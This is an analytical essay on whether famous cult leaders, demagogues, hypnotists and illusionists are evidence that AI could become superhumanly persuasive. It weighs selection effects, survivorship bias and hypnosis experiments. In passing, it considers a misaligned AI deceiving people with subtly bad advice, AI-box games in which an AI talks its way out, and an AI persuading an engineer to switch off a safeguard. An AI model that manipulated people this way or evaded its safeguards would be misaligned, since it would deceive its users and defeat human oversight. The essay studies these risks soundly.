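# Famous human persuaders as evidence for superhuman AI persuasion

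## The argument from famous persuaders to superhuman AI

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to persuade clearly better than the best human persuaders, across many people and many subjects. Writers on AI risk care about it because a program without a body can still act in the world through people who do what it asks. The usual argument that it is possible starts from cult leaders, confidence tricksters, demagogues and star negotiators. If one man without money or office could gather thousands who gave up everything for him, the argument goes, then extreme persuasive power exists, and a capable enough machine could match or surpass it. People who argue this way often call these cases an existence proof, meaning that a thing must be possible if it has already happened.

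Most of the issues came up in an exchange between two bloggers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thought an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology, but doubted that it could found cults any better than the best founders in history. Doing so would take a "super-Hubbard", whose movement would attract even people who normally want nothing to do with cults.

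Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied first that the burden of proof lay on the other side. Socrates might have supposed that it never gets colder than about 40°F, since Athens seldom does, and been wrong by some five hundred degrees. Physicists accept absolute zero as a real limit because they have experiments and a theory behind it. Alexander had seen nothing comparable for persuasion, so he declined to assume that the most extreme manipulator on record was the most extreme one possible. He also denied that Hubbard held the record, arguing that people stop calling someone a cult leader once he succeeds beyond a certain point. He put Hitler a level above Hubbard, for rising from a fringe party to dictatorship in about ten years. He put Muhammad a level above Hitler, because a merchant who began by converting his own family left a movement that a fifth of humanity still follows.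 He added that he was not accusing Muhammad of evil or manipulation. He concluded that the level to worry about is the one above Muhammad's.

Neither reply fully answers nostalgebraist's question about people who resist cults. Alexander pointed to the size of followings, but a movement can grow to millions by finding people who were already half ready to join, without winning over anyone who would have said no to Hubbard. Alexander does offer some more relevant evidence in stories of people who hated Hitler, went to hear him out of curiosity and came away committed, but there is no count of those who went, listened and still hated him. The comparison with temperature gives a good reason not to treat the observed extreme as the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

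Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, later quoted the exchange and expanded the argument. He starts with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, since for them "we have an existence proof". He then supposes that it can read every signal the other person gives, think without a time limit, draw on vast knowledge and never make an emotional blunder. It could also rehearse the conversation with simulated people, trying many possible continuations and choosing the best, much as game-playing programs do. Mowshowitz thinks the result would be a "persuasion monster", though he grants that nobody knows how early this ability would arrive compared with others. He finds the opposite view absurd and admits, with some humour, that he has failed to talk anyone out of it.

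The existence proof covers only an AI that imitates famous persuaders. Everything Mowshowitz adds is a prediction without a human example to support it, and some of his additions are safer than others. Machines clearly do have the knowledge, but rehearsal helps only to the extent that the simulated people respond as the real ones would. A planner that practises against a poor model of someone will find words that work on the model but may not work on the person.

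### Four premises

Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. Some people have had extreme influence over others.
2. Their influence came from a personal skill at persuasion.
3. An AI can acquire that skill.
4. An AI can become better at it than any human has been.

Few people dispute the claim about influence. The argument depends mostly on the claim about skill, which is easy to miss because people who tell stories about great persuaders usually assume it. But persuaders can also get results by choosing easy targets, spending years on the work, cutting people off from their families, surrounding them with believers, or using money, rank or armed men. Learning to talk exactly like Hubbard would not give an AI any of these other means of influence.

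The human record provides no direct evidence that AI can surpass the best human persuaders, because it includes only humans. That claim has to rest on Alexander's point about limits or on measurement. The argument from famous persuaders could also fail even if its conclusion is true. If every famous persuader owed his results to luck and armed men, an AI might still argue better than people do, but the claim would need other evidence.

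Most of the historical evidence bears on the premise about skill. This includes evidence on how many people refuse to join high-demand groups (groups that claim most of their members' time, money, relationships and beliefs, commonly called cults) and how these groups keep those who join. It also includes evidence on how stage hypnotists pick volunteers and con artists pick victims, and measurements of how many votes a demagogue's speeches added to those he would have won anyway. Comparisons of the best salespeople, negotiators and fundraisers with average ones bear on this premise too, and they also indicate how high a standard an AI would have to beat.

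Whether an AI can acquire the power to make people dependent on it, isolate them, or command crowds, authority and money is a separate question from whether it can surpass human persuaders. Answering the second question requires reasons for or against a ceiling near the human best, and trials that compare AI with expert persuaders. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems persuaded better in text than human experts on policy questions and gifts to charity. The experts matched the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it. These results are direct evidence that AI can surpass humans at the kind of persuasion tested, but they are not evidence about how Hubbard got his followers.

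### The doubters

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, said in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he was confident the greatest intelligence in the universe could not construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He is almost certainly right, but hardly anyone who argues from Hubbard needs to deny this, since Hubbard did not persuade people in ten words. Earlier in the interview, Caplan said that a psychologically normal person can hardly follow a very biased news source for a long time without picking up its views, and he spoke of "some kind of brainwashing" in the long run. Caplan therefore allows for large effects from long exposure, and an AI that talks to someone daily for a year is more like the biased news source than the ten words.

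Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), disputes the premise about skill. He says famous politicians rose to power once or twice, and he knows of no good example of one who did it repeatedly in different political environments. He would rather say that the right person was in the right place at the right time. He says that in sales, beyond a fairly low bar, the best predictors of success are finding the right audience and making many attempts. He also suspects that persuasion, unlike chess, has a low skill ceiling.

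The rarity of repeat successes among politicians is only weak evidence against their talent, because a politician who wins power tries to keep it and has no reason to start again in another country. But the rarity also weakens Alexander's argument, since it is hard to tell talent from timing when each person has succeeded only once.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers the objection from luck by arguing that an artificial superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) can do whatever Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte could do. Lenin failed for years until war gave him his opening, and an AI can fail for years as well. It can also back many human proxies at once, then concentrate its support on those who make progress. This may be a sound plan, but it gives up the premise about skill, because the results now come from waiting and from the number of attempts, roughly as a venture capital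 fund's profits do. The essay argues separately for skill on the grounds that dictators had an open, calculated desire for power far more often than other people do, which suggests that they were steering towards it. But the same pattern would appear if ambition only determined who tried.

### What counts as persuasion

Part of the dispute is over definitions because, as *my brush with superhuman persuasion* notes, people define superhuman persuasion loosely and mean different things by it. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication that they remain free to reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons they can inspect. The two overlap, since a swindler's victim is deceived but could still have walked away. Coercion is influence by threat, force or the removal of alternatives,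 and it is not persuasion. A machine would be superhuman at persuasion if it clearly beat the best humans with most audiences and on most subjects, even if many people were never persuaded.

Some writers define superpersuasion much more broadly. One commentator thought for a year and a half that the idea made no sense, until a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery, deception, hypnotism and drugs all counted. The commentator changed sides without learning anything new about people or machines. On the narrower definitions, blackmail is coercion, deception is manipulation, a drug is not communication, and a bribe works through money. The Justified Posteriors podcast episode *Scaling Laws Meet Persuasion* (2025) raises the same difficulty, asking whether only rhetoric counts, or also a mathematical proof, or an AI's offer of money to whoever lets it out of its box.

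The choice of definition changes how much evidence the famous cases provide. On the wide definition, Alexander's ranking stands, because influence gained with armies counts. On the narrow one, comparing Muhammad or Hitler with Hubbard requires excluding what Muhammad's followers gained by conquest and what Hitler gained by terror, and it is not obvious that the order would stay the same.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who hold that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, narrow the question in another way. In a passage that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that events have falsified or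 soon will. The experiments that Clark describes do seem to undercut the view that expert humans are unbeatable at persuasion in general. They are weaker evidence against the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and whether giving to charity goes against one's own interest is debatable.

Another objection is that all of these definitions suggest the wrong picture. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people imagine a salesman working on a reluctant customer, whereas it will be in people's interest to trust what a capable AI says. The danger is that a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, could give one piece of bad advice that people fail to notice, or notice but do not follow up. This is manipulation, since it works by deceiving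 people, but the closest human parallel is a dishonest family accountant, so Hubbard and Hitler are a poor guide to how far it could go.

### How strong a claim

People who discuss superhuman AI persuasion may have very different powers in mind, and writers on the subject have sorted these into levels. An AI at the lowest level can explain a well-supported idea convincingly but cannot move people as a friend or a decent salesman could. An AI at the next level can. Above that is the power of a charismatic leader, who gives people goals they would never have chosen for themselves. Rasputin, Hitler and Steve Jobs are common examples, but each one's influence has a less impressive explanation. Rasputin was influential largely because the tsar and tsarina believed he could heal their son, and others who saw what was happening murdered him.

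The famous cases reach that level but don't exceed it, and superhuman persuasion begins just above it. The most modest version would be an AI that is only as persuasive as the great leaders but talks to a vast number of people separately and gives each the arguments that suit them. It would need access to all those people. The gain from tailoring is also uncertain, because advertisers, political movements and religions already divide up their audiences, and sorting people into a hundred or so types may capture most of the differences that matter.

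A stronger claim is that an AI could be "hypnotic", getting people to do things they would never normally do, by means that nobody understands. Human hypnosis is a poor precedent, because it needs a suggestible subject in a receptive setting and, by the usual account, cannot make people harm themselves or others. In the AI-box role-plays of the 2000s, a person playing an AI tried to talk another person into releasing it. These games are weak evidence for any of the higher levels of persuasion, because there were few of them and the players did not publish the transcripts.

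The top level is control over any action the body can perform. Defenders of this possibility point out that someone who knows an AI model's internal numbers can construct harmless-looking inputs that force a particular output, and argue that perhaps brains have similar weak points. But nobody has the internal numbers of a brain, and conversation would give an AI only limited information about them. Caplan's ten words are an objection only to this level. They don't count against the AI with a vast number of separate conversations, which is several levels lower. Citing Hubbard as evidence that machines could talk anyone into anything makes the same mistake in the other direction.

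## How to test whether a famous case shows persuasive power

Five questions help separate persuasive skill from other possible causes of a large following, though the historical record is seldom enough to answer all of them.

1. How many people did the persuader approach? This number, which includes everyone who refused, is the denominator. Fifty converts out of sixty people would be extraordinary. Fifty out of 60,000 is fewer than one in a thousand, and a dull leaflet might do as well. Where nobody recorded the refusals, a large following is weak evidence of skill.

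2. How did the persuader choose these people, or how did they choose themselves? Selection means results that depend on whom he approached or who stayed, and not on what he did to them. Success with people picked at random, or with declared opponents, counts in favour of skill. Success with people who had come looking for a leader counts for much less, as it does for stage hypnotists, who screen their volunteers before the act begins.

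3. What acted besides words? Money or armed men can get results for a mediocre talker. The early days of a movement are therefore better evidence than its height, since a founder with nine followers and no money has little except his words to work with.

4. What would have happened without this person? If rivals with a similar message did about as well at the same time, the moment deserves much of the credit. Eileen Barker, in *New Religious Movements*, a sociologist's survey of the field, notes that the United States relaxed its immigration laws in 1965 and so let in a number of gurus, which helped religions of Eastern origin to grow there. A guru with a large Californian following in 1970 may have been gifted, but he also had a visa that earlier gurus would have struggled to get.

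5. Did the same person succeed again with new people? A second success in a different place, starting from nothing, is strong evidence of skill. A second attempt that fails is only weak evidence against it.

We notice famous cases because they succeeded, while the failures go unnoticed. This survivorship bias makes each of these questions harder to answer. Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, gives some idea of how many movements go unnoticed. The public first noticed the religious movements of the post-war decades through the Manson murders, the kidnapping of Patty Hearst and the deaths of more than 900 members of the People's Temple in Guyana. Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, had over 4,500 organisations on file when Barker wrote, and she thought there were far more.

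### The prediction trick

A racing tipster who knows nothing about horses can create survivorship bias on purpose. He picks five races with six horses in each. The races can turn out in 6^5 = 7,776 ways, so he writes to 7,776 people. He divides them into six equal groups and names a different horse to each group. Whichever horse wins, 1,296 people have received a correct tip. He drops everyone else and repeats the process with those 1,296. After the second race, 216 people have seen only correct tips. That number falls to 36 after the third race, 6 after the fourth, and one after the fifth.

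Derren Brown's *The System* (2008), a Channel 4 programme by the British illusionist, followed the one person left, a single mother from London who did not know that thousands of others had received different tips. Walker (2008), in *Derren Brown*, a review of the programme, explains that the last 36 people filmed themselves betting and that the last six each went to a racecourse with a different horse. The producers would therefore have had their footage whoever won. For a sixth race the woman raised £4,000, a quarter of it from her father, and Brown placed the bet. The horse lost. (Brown then produced a slip for the winning horse, which Walker thought spoiled the lesson.)

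The woman had some excuse for believing in the system. A tipster who guesses at random will give a particular person five winners only once in 7,776 tries, and she could see only her own five tips. Viewers at home, before Brown explained the trick, had much less excuse. Someone was bound to receive five correct tips and the programme was bound to be about that person, so her winning streak was no evidence that the system worked. Readers of cult founders' biographies are in the same position as those viewers. The sixth race was a better test because no one had filtered its result in advance, but it may still have been unfair. Walker suspected that Brown had picked a likely loser so that the programme could make its point.

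Brown's programme also shows how the five questions depend on one another. The woman would not have made the bet without Brown, so he changed what she did. He could also repeat this by writing to another 7,776 people. A case can therefore pass the tests of counterfactual effect and repetition without any eloquence. Repetition is evidence of skill at talking only if the persuader approaches a similar number and kind of people each time, with no more help than other persuaders have, and Brown had more. Another review, The Medium Is Not Enough's *Derren Brown* (2008), doubted that the woman would have bet so much without Brown there. Its writer admitted that he would probably bet too if Brown asked him to on camera, since nothing very bad was likely to follow.

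The trick also wasn't pure chance. The arithmetic guarantees that someone *receives* five correct tips, but that person might have deleted the emails after the first one. Those who kept reading and started betting had selected themselves. The trick takes fewer messages when each round has fewer possible outcomes. A reader's comment under Evolving Thoughts' *How to get an improbable outcome* (2008) describes a stock-market version in which a swindler writes to 16,000 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. After five rounds, 500 people have received only correct predictions, and he asks them for money.

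### Ten thousand founders of equal skill

Brown's programme also showed him tossing ten heads in a row, which has a one in 1,024 chance of happening in ten tosses. He had tossed the coin for about nine hours to get it. Similarly, if enough people tried to found movements, some could grow large by chance.

Suppose that 10,000 founders, all equally skilled, start with 10 members each. In every round each group either doubles or halves, with equal chances, and there are ten rounds. A group that doubles every time ends with 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 members. The chance of that is one in 1,024, so about ten founders (10,000 ÷ 1,024) should manage it. The expected results for all of them are:

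| Rounds in which the group doubled | Members at the end | Number of founders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 10 |
| 9 | 2,560 | 98 |
| 8 | 640 | 439 |
| 7 | 160 | 1,172 |
| 6 | 40 | 2,051 |
| 5 | 10 | 2,461 |
| 4 or fewer | fewer than 3 | 3,770 |

The most successful 108 or so founders, about one in a hundred, end up with more than a third of all the members. Only luck separates the top ten from the rest, though biographers would no doubt find something in each one's childhood to explain his hold over people. If those ten started again with ten new members each, the chance that at least one would reach 10,240 again is about 1%.

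Ten thousand is a plausible number of founders, since Barker puts the number of new religious movements worldwide somewhere in the lower tens of thousands. Some have 20 members or fewer, and very few can credibly claim millions. *What are New Religious Movements?* (Bishop, 2021) cites the sociologist Rodney Stark's estimate that no more than one religious movement in 1,000 will attract over 100,000 followers and last a century. That is close to the model's one in 1,024, but only by coincidence, because the choice of ten rounds is arbitrary and 10,240 members is far short of 100,000.

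The sizes of real religions offer a slightly better check. Ausloos and Petroni, in *Statistical Dynamics of Religions and Adherents*, analysed two data sets, the larger covering 150 religions in 103 countries. The sizes fit a log-normal curve, which results when many independent factors multiply together, as they do in the founders model. But a Weibull curve, often used to model how long things last before they fail, fits about equally well. *Statistical dynamics of religion evolutions* (2008) also finds that the two fit with the same precision, and gets its log-normal curve from preferential attachment, in which religions that already have many followers gain more. Differences in skill would stretch the curve too, if a gifted founder's group grew faster in every round. The sizes are therefore compatible with pure luck but are not evidence for it. The data are also poorest on very small groups,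 where most of the failed founders would be.

The model leaves out much besides skill. It treats each round as independent, but a real group that grew last year has more friends and relatives to recruit from this year. Pitchford, Bader and Stark write in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* that groups tend to grow fastest when members keep or form attachments to outsiders, and that the Mormons' extensive door-to-door work accounts for very little of their growth compared with such connections. They add that a movement's chances depend on where it is, because places differ in how far the state protects an established religion and in whether competing groups leave some people's needs unmet. The model has no geography or competitors, and because its groups cannot die, some founders finish with less than one member.

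*The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) attributes the growth of the Latter-day Saints to what their church teaches, how it teaches it, and its organisational and social capacities. If Stark is right, that growth had little to do with chance, and the coin-tossing model is wrong about the Mormons. But his explanation gives limited support to the argument from famous persuaders, because a movement's organisation and friendship networks can go on working long after its founder dies. Joseph Smith, who founded the church, died in 1844.

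### An accounting formula

A simple formula keeps the possible sources of success apart:

converts = people approached × share susceptible × success rate among the susceptible

Susceptible people are those whom some competent recruiter could win over at that time with that message. Suppose a brilliant talker approaches 1,000 people, of whom 10% are susceptible, and wins over half of the susceptible ones. He has 50 converts. A poor talker who wins over only 5% of the susceptible gets the same number by approaching 10,000 people from the same population. A third recruiter, who is good at spotting likely converts, can also get 50 from 1,000 people. If half of the people he picks are susceptible, he has to win over only 10% of them. The three look equally persuasive if we count only their converts.

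Even the number of converts depends on who is counted. Barker reports that Hubbard's Church of Scientology counts everyone who has ever taken one of its courses as a Scientologist, including people who have not been in touch for years. Membership in many of these movements turns over quickly, so the number who ever joined can be several times the number who belong at any moment. Hubbard's following is much larger on the first count than on the second.

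The other terms in the formula are usually missing. Stark and John Lofland studied conversion to the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in the 1960s and took narrative notes. Pitchford and colleagues admit that these notes contained far too little information on people who had spent a good deal of time with the group and never joined, so Stark and Lofland could not test their explanation as thoroughly as they wanted. Without data on the people who refused, nobody can tell a high success rate from a well-chosen audience. Later studies of recruitment did count refusals, so high-demand groups are one of the few kinds of case where the denominator is available.

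The formula also limits what better talking can achieve, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. A brilliant talker who already wins half the susceptible people he approaches could at most double his converts by becoming perfect. To gain more than that, he would have to approach more people, choose them better, or win people whom no existing recruiter could win. The "super-Hubbard" that nostalgebraist doubted would have to do the last of these. Experiments can test for this more cleanly than history can. If researchers randomly assign people to persuaders, each persuader gets a similar mix of susceptible and resistant people, so a large enough difference in results must come from the persuaders themselves.

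### When selection and skill go together

Evidence of selection in a case does not rule out skill. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 founders in the founders model are talented, so that their groups double in 80% of rounds, while the other 9,900 have the usual even chances. About 11 talented founders reach 10,240 members (100 × 0.8^10), along with about 10 ordinary ones. Talented founders are then 1% of all founders but about half of the most successful, so a famous founder is quite likely to be gifted, even though luck and survivorship bias have shaped the list of famous founders. If only 10 founders are talented, the proportion among the winners falls to about one in ten. The winners' biographies are not enough to determine which assumption is nearer the truth.

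With the same numbers, a second success is much more informative than a second failure. If the 21 winners from the first version all started again, about one of the talented founders would reach the top again, and there would be roughly a 1% chance that any of the ordinary founders did. Someone who succeeded twice would therefore almost certainly be talented. A second failure would prove little, because about nine in ten of the talented founders would fail too.

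Finding susceptible people can take skill, but the skill is in judging people rather than changing their minds. The novelist Will Self describes how Derren Brown questions volunteers who are already suggestible enough to have come forward, watches for small involuntary reactions, and keeps those who will do as he wants. An AI might become very good at this. A program that holds thousands of conversations can learn which kinds of reply tend to lead to agreement and drop the other conversations early. A larger share of the people it spends time on would then be susceptible, and it could do them a great deal of harm without being any better than an ordinary salesman at changing a reluctant mind.

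However, choosing targets helps a persuader only when someone else would do. A swindler can take money from anyone who has it. But if an AI needs one particular engineer to switch off a safeguard, and that engineer is not susceptible, the AI must either change the engineer's mind or find another way.

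## Stage hypnosis and mentalism

A stage hypnotist needs perhaps ten people out of an audience of several hundred. The audience doesn't mind which ten, so he never has to win over a particular person. Much of the result depends on how he chooses the ten, although the act looks like one man controlling others.

In 1971 the psychologists W. B. Meeker and Theodore Barber published *Toward an Explanation of Stage Hypnosis*, which explained these shows without assuming that the hypnotist has any special power. They argued that ordinary people respond to suggestions more readily than most of us suppose, even without being hypnotised. The hypnotist picks the most responsive people, puts them in a setting where everyone expects them to obey, and uses some trickery.

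### How a show selects its performers

People who dread hypnosis seldom buy tickets to a hypnosis show, so the audience is partly selected before the show begins. During his opening talk, the performer Grant Saunders watches for people who are playful and want to be on stage. The hypnotist then tests the whole audience. Nautilus' *Are You Hypnotizable?* (2024) describes a test that its writer sat through as a new university student in New Zealand. The hypnotist asked roughly 200 students to close their eyes, clasp their hands and imagine a thread winding round them until they could not pull them apart. After a few minutes he told them to try, and he looked for the students who couldn't.

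Performers are open about starting with a large group and narrowing it down. *Is Stage Hypnosis Fake?*, by Mike Mandel Hypnosis, a company that trains hypnotists, defends this as good practice.

Even crude tests can raise the share of highly suggestible people in a group. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 200 students are highly suggestible, and that the hand test passes 80% of them and 25% of the other 180. Then 61 people pass (16 + 45), and about a quarter of them are highly suggestible, up from a tenth. If the hypnotist gives those 61 a second test with the same pass rates and sends the failures back to their seats, about 24 remain (13 + 11). Just over half of them are highly suggestible, although the hypnotist has not made anyone more suggestible.

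Repeated testing helps less in practice, because someone whom the first test wrongly lets through will probably get through the next as well. Michael Heap, a British hypnosis specialist who has given expert evidence in court cases about stage shows, cites a 1992 study by Crawford and colleagues in his blog post *Hypnosis on the Stage* (2025). According to Heap, the study found that people who had taken part in a stage show were more suggestible than average, but not extremely so. Laboratories need a lengthy procedure to pick out highly suggestible people reliably. Selection alone therefore can't explain why nearly everyone left on stage performs so well.

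Much of the remaining effect comes from the audience. In *Stage Hypnosis and Will*, Heap (2026) compares stage volunteers with laboratory subjects given similar suggestions. When told that they are sleepy, laboratory subjects show little outward change, while stage volunteers slump over one another and slide to the floor. When told that they are children again, laboratory subjects may at most speak a little more softly, while stage volunteers giggle, run about and fight. Yet the laboratory subjects may report equally vivid experiences, so Heap sees no reason to think that stage volunteers are in a deeper trance. The volunteers know that the audience has paid for a show. The theatre scholar Cynthia Stroud, who interviewed volunteers and read hypnotists' training manuals, sees similarities between the hypnotists' techniques and the training of actors.

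Some hypnotists also cheat. They lower the microphone and whisper to a volunteer to play along, or they plant an accomplice whom the real volunteers then copy. A subtler method is to tell a volunteer he cannot get out of his chair and then give him no time to try. In the "human plank", a volunteer lies rigid between two chairs while the hypnotist stands on him. A reasonably strong adult can do this without hypnosis. When the British government revised its guidance on stage hypnosis in 1996, it accepted a sceptical performer's observation that volunteers who are told there is a bomb under their chair do not react as if they truly believed it.

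Stage hypnosis may not require hypnosis. Heap attended a school show by Martin Taylor, a stage hypnotist who uses no hypnotic induction (the opening routine, usually relaxation, that is supposed to bring on a trance) and who insisted throughout that nobody was hypnotised. The volunteers behaved as they do at any other stage hypnosis show. The American mentalist Kreskin believed in trances for nineteen years, then found that he could get the same results without them. He offered $25,000 to anyone who could prove that a hypnotic trance exists. Three people tried and failed, but this is weak evidence because the outcome depends heavily on what would count as proof.

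### The suggestibility scales

Psychologists measure hypnotic suggestibility, also called hypnotisability, with standard scripts. A tester reads out an induction and then a series of suggestions, such as that an outstretched arm is growing too heavy to hold up. The score is the number of suggestions that take effect, commonly out of twelve. Testers use the Stanford scales for individuals and the Harvard Group Scale for groups. By common estimates, about 10–15% of people score high and a similar share score low, although the figures depend on the cutoffs researchers choose.

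Since everyone hears the same words, the differences in score come mostly from the listeners. A brilliant hypnotist might raise everyone's score somewhat, but even a dull tester reading from a card will find some people who respond to almost everything. Researchers can even use a recording, as *Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?* (2008) did with some of its subjects.

Differences in hypnotizability also last. In *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989), Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo retested 50 people in 1985 who had taken the Stanford test as students between 1958 and 1962, and again in 1970. The correlation between scores was 0.64 over the first ten years, 0.82 over the next fifteen and 0.71 over the full twenty-five, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept exactly the same relative position. The median change was one point out of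 twelve. A correlation of 0.71 implies that people who scored two standard deviations above average as students would on average still be about 1.4 standard deviations above it (2 × 0.71) in middle age.

*Long-term and short-term stability of behavioral and subjective indexes of hypnotizability* (Spanos et al., 1994) found that hypnotizability was highly stable over a short interval but only moderately stable over a longer one. In the 2008 experiment, scores fell significantly at the second session as people lost interest, and their expectations and subjective experiences accounted for a sizable part of the variation between them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation mostly reflects how people rank, and everyone's score can fall while the ranking stays the same. A hypnotist choosing volunteers needs only the ranking. But the 2008 result suggests that the scales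 partly measure expectation and interest, both of which a good showman can raise.

### Snakes and acid

Some volunteers say after a show that the hypnotist could have made them do anything. Two early experiments seemed to support them. In 1939 Rowland asked four deeply hypnotised people to pick up a live rattlesnake, and three tried to, though a sheet of invisible glass protected them. He also asked two deeply hypnotised people to throw sulphuric acid at an assistant's face, and both did. When he invited 42 unhypnotised people to pick up the snake, all but one were frightened and would not come close to its box. In 1952 Young reported that seven of eight hypnotised subjects carried out similar acts.

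But Rowland had pressed his hypnotised subjects hard and had not pressed the other 42 in the same way. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans repeated the work with better controls at the University of Sydney in 1960, and reported it in *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965). They chose six students who had proved deeply hypnotisable over at least two hour-long sessions, and six who had shown no response in at least two sessions. Evans told the unresponsive six to pretend to be hypnotised and to try to fool an experienced hypnotist. The hypnotist was Orne, who did not know who was pretending, so he could not treat the groups differently even by accident.

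Each subject sat in front of a box with a window and first took out harmless things: a coin, a piece of chalk, a lizard and a green tree snake. Orne then asked for three acts that looked dangerous. First, an assistant in thick gloves put a venomous red-bellied black snake in the box, and Orne asked the subject to pick it up. The experimenters had secretly lowered a sheet of glass across the window. Next, Orne poured fuming nitric acid over a coin, let the subject watch the coin dissolve for about a minute, and asked him to take it out with his bare hand. This acid was real, and the subject plunged his hand into soapy water immediately afterwards. Finally, Orne secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour and told the subject to throw it in the assistant's face.

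Orne and Evans also tested students who were neither hypnotised nor pretending to be. With some, Orne acted as though he took it for granted that they would comply, and with others as though he expected them to refuse.

| Subjects | What Orne's manner conveyed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hypnotised | They would comply | 5 attempted all three acts |
| 6 pretending to be hypnotised | They would comply | All 6 attempted all three acts |
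| 6 awake, told they were a control group | They would comply | 5 attempted both acts with acid, but 2 of these refused the snake |
| 6 awake, treated like Rowland's controls | They would refuse | 3 tried to pick up the snake; 1 attempted both acts with acid |
| The 5 compliant hypnotised subjects, awake the next day | They need not comply | 2 tried to pick up the snake and threw the acid; 1 other took out the coin |

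The sixth hypnotised subject became so upset at the harmless lizard that the experimenters could not go on.

In interviews afterwards, nearly all those who had complied said they had felt quite safe. They had strong feelings about the tasks, but they assumed responsible scientists would not let anyone come to harm. Some thought the snake had been milked of its venom. Others doubted the liquid was acid or expected the assistant to duck. One believed the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. When the experimenters informally showed the same tasks to faculty colleagues, every one of them refused even to touch the coin, and no amount of pressure changed their minds.

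Trust in the setting therefore explains most of what Rowland attributed to hypnosis. That trust was largely justified because the experimenters had taken precautions, so the subjects were reasoning fairly well about their situation. Orne's manner also mattered a great deal. He and Evans wrote that the experimenter could virtually decide the outcome in advance by subtly conveying which one he expected. They admitted that their groups were too small for statistical tests, so they could have missed a modest extra effect of hypnosis. The hypnotised subjects did say they felt less worried about the consequences under hypnosis than awake.

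Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis can make people act against their morals. They doubted that any laboratory could find out, because volunteers will assume that whatever a scientist asks them to do is safe. Orne (1962) had already called the question unresolved in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, after reviewing experiments and criminal cases that often contradicted one another. The popular claim that people under hypnosis won't do anything they would refuse to do awake has no better experimental support than the opposite claim.

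### Is hypnosis a special state?

Psychologists also disagree about what happens to the people who do respond. Ernest Hilgard, one of the three who followed the students for 25 years, thought that hypnosis divides consciousness, so that one stream of mental activity follows the hypnotist while another keeps processing information outside the person's awareness. Nicholas Spanos held the social-cognitive view that hypnotised people use ordinary mental processes to do what they think the situation calls for. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, he and his colleagues gathered evidence that highly motivated people who are not hypnotised often do as well as hypnotised people at reducing pain, forgetting, behaving like children and hallucinating.

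A lecture experiment gives the social-cognitive side some of its best support. In *The nature of hypnosis*, Orne (1959) led one class of students to believe that hypnotised people develop a stiffness in the dominant hand, a symptom he had made up. Volunteers from that class tended to show the stiffness when he later hypnotised them, while volunteers from a class that had not heard about it did not. Much of what people do under hypnosis may be what they have heard that hypnotised people do. Cosmic Pancakes' *What Is Hypnosis?* relates Graham Wagstaff's three-step account, in which subjects work out what the role requires, use normal mental strategies to make the experience feel real, and simply comply where that fails.

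The psychologist John Kihlstrom objects to one kind of evidence on this side. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, he points out that an experimenter can encourage people so strongly that they act out the response without having the experience. If so, equal behaviour in motivated and hypnotised subjects does not prove that the same thing is happening in their minds. Brain-imaging studies also count against the idea that hypnosis is all an act. Irving Kirsch and Wayne Braffman take a middle position, rejecting the claim that subjects are merely acting but crediting the effects to imaginative suggestibility, the ability to experience what one imagines as if it were real, which people have with or without hypnosis. Heap's recent posts are close to this view. He thinks an induction only raises people's motivation and their expectation of responding, and that there are other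 ways to do both.

The dispute does not matter much for judging the hypnotist's own power. Hilgard, Spanos and Kirsch all explain the response mainly by something in the subject, such as a capacity for divided awareness, a willingness to take on a role or a vivid imagination. A real trance would be evidence of a powerful hypnotist only if some hypnotists could induce it in people who score near zero on the scales.

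### Forcing a card

Mentalists are performers who appear to read or control minds, and some of their methods work on nearly everyone. In a card force, a magician influences which card a spectator takes while the choice still feels free. In *Influencing Choice Without Awareness* (2015), Jay Olson, Ronald Rensink and colleagues measured how well this works. A magician flipped through a deck and asked people to choose a card. He influenced the choice 98% of the time, and only 9% of the people noticed. In a second experiment, people watched cards flash up on a computer screen, one of them for longer than the rest. This worked much less often, so the magician's handling of the deck evidently mattered a good deal.

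The card-force experiment had a 98% success rate and recorded the refusals, so selection can explain very little of the result. This makes it a far better demonstration of influence than anything on a hypnotist's stage. The force is a form of manipulation, since the spectator cannot inspect what influenced his choice, but he also doesn't care whether he gets the ten of hearts or the four of clubs. The experiment shows that a skilled person can reliably steer an indifferent choice, but it doesn't measure how well he would do with someone who wanted a particular card.

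### "The Heist" and "The Push"

Two of Derren Brown's television specials seem to show influence over choices that people care about very much. In *The Heist* (2006), he tried to get respectable business people to rob a security guard without ever telling them to. Thirteen people who had answered press advertisements came to what they thought was a motivational seminar. The producers had looked for open, responsive people with no criminal record, and a psychologist had judged the participants robust enough to take part. Brown encouraged the group to steal sweets from a shop, which all but two did, and then dropped four people. He put the other nine through a version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiment, in which a scientist tells the subject to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks that are actually fake. More than half went up to 450 volts. Brown picked four finalists,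 and three of them held up the guard with toy guns.

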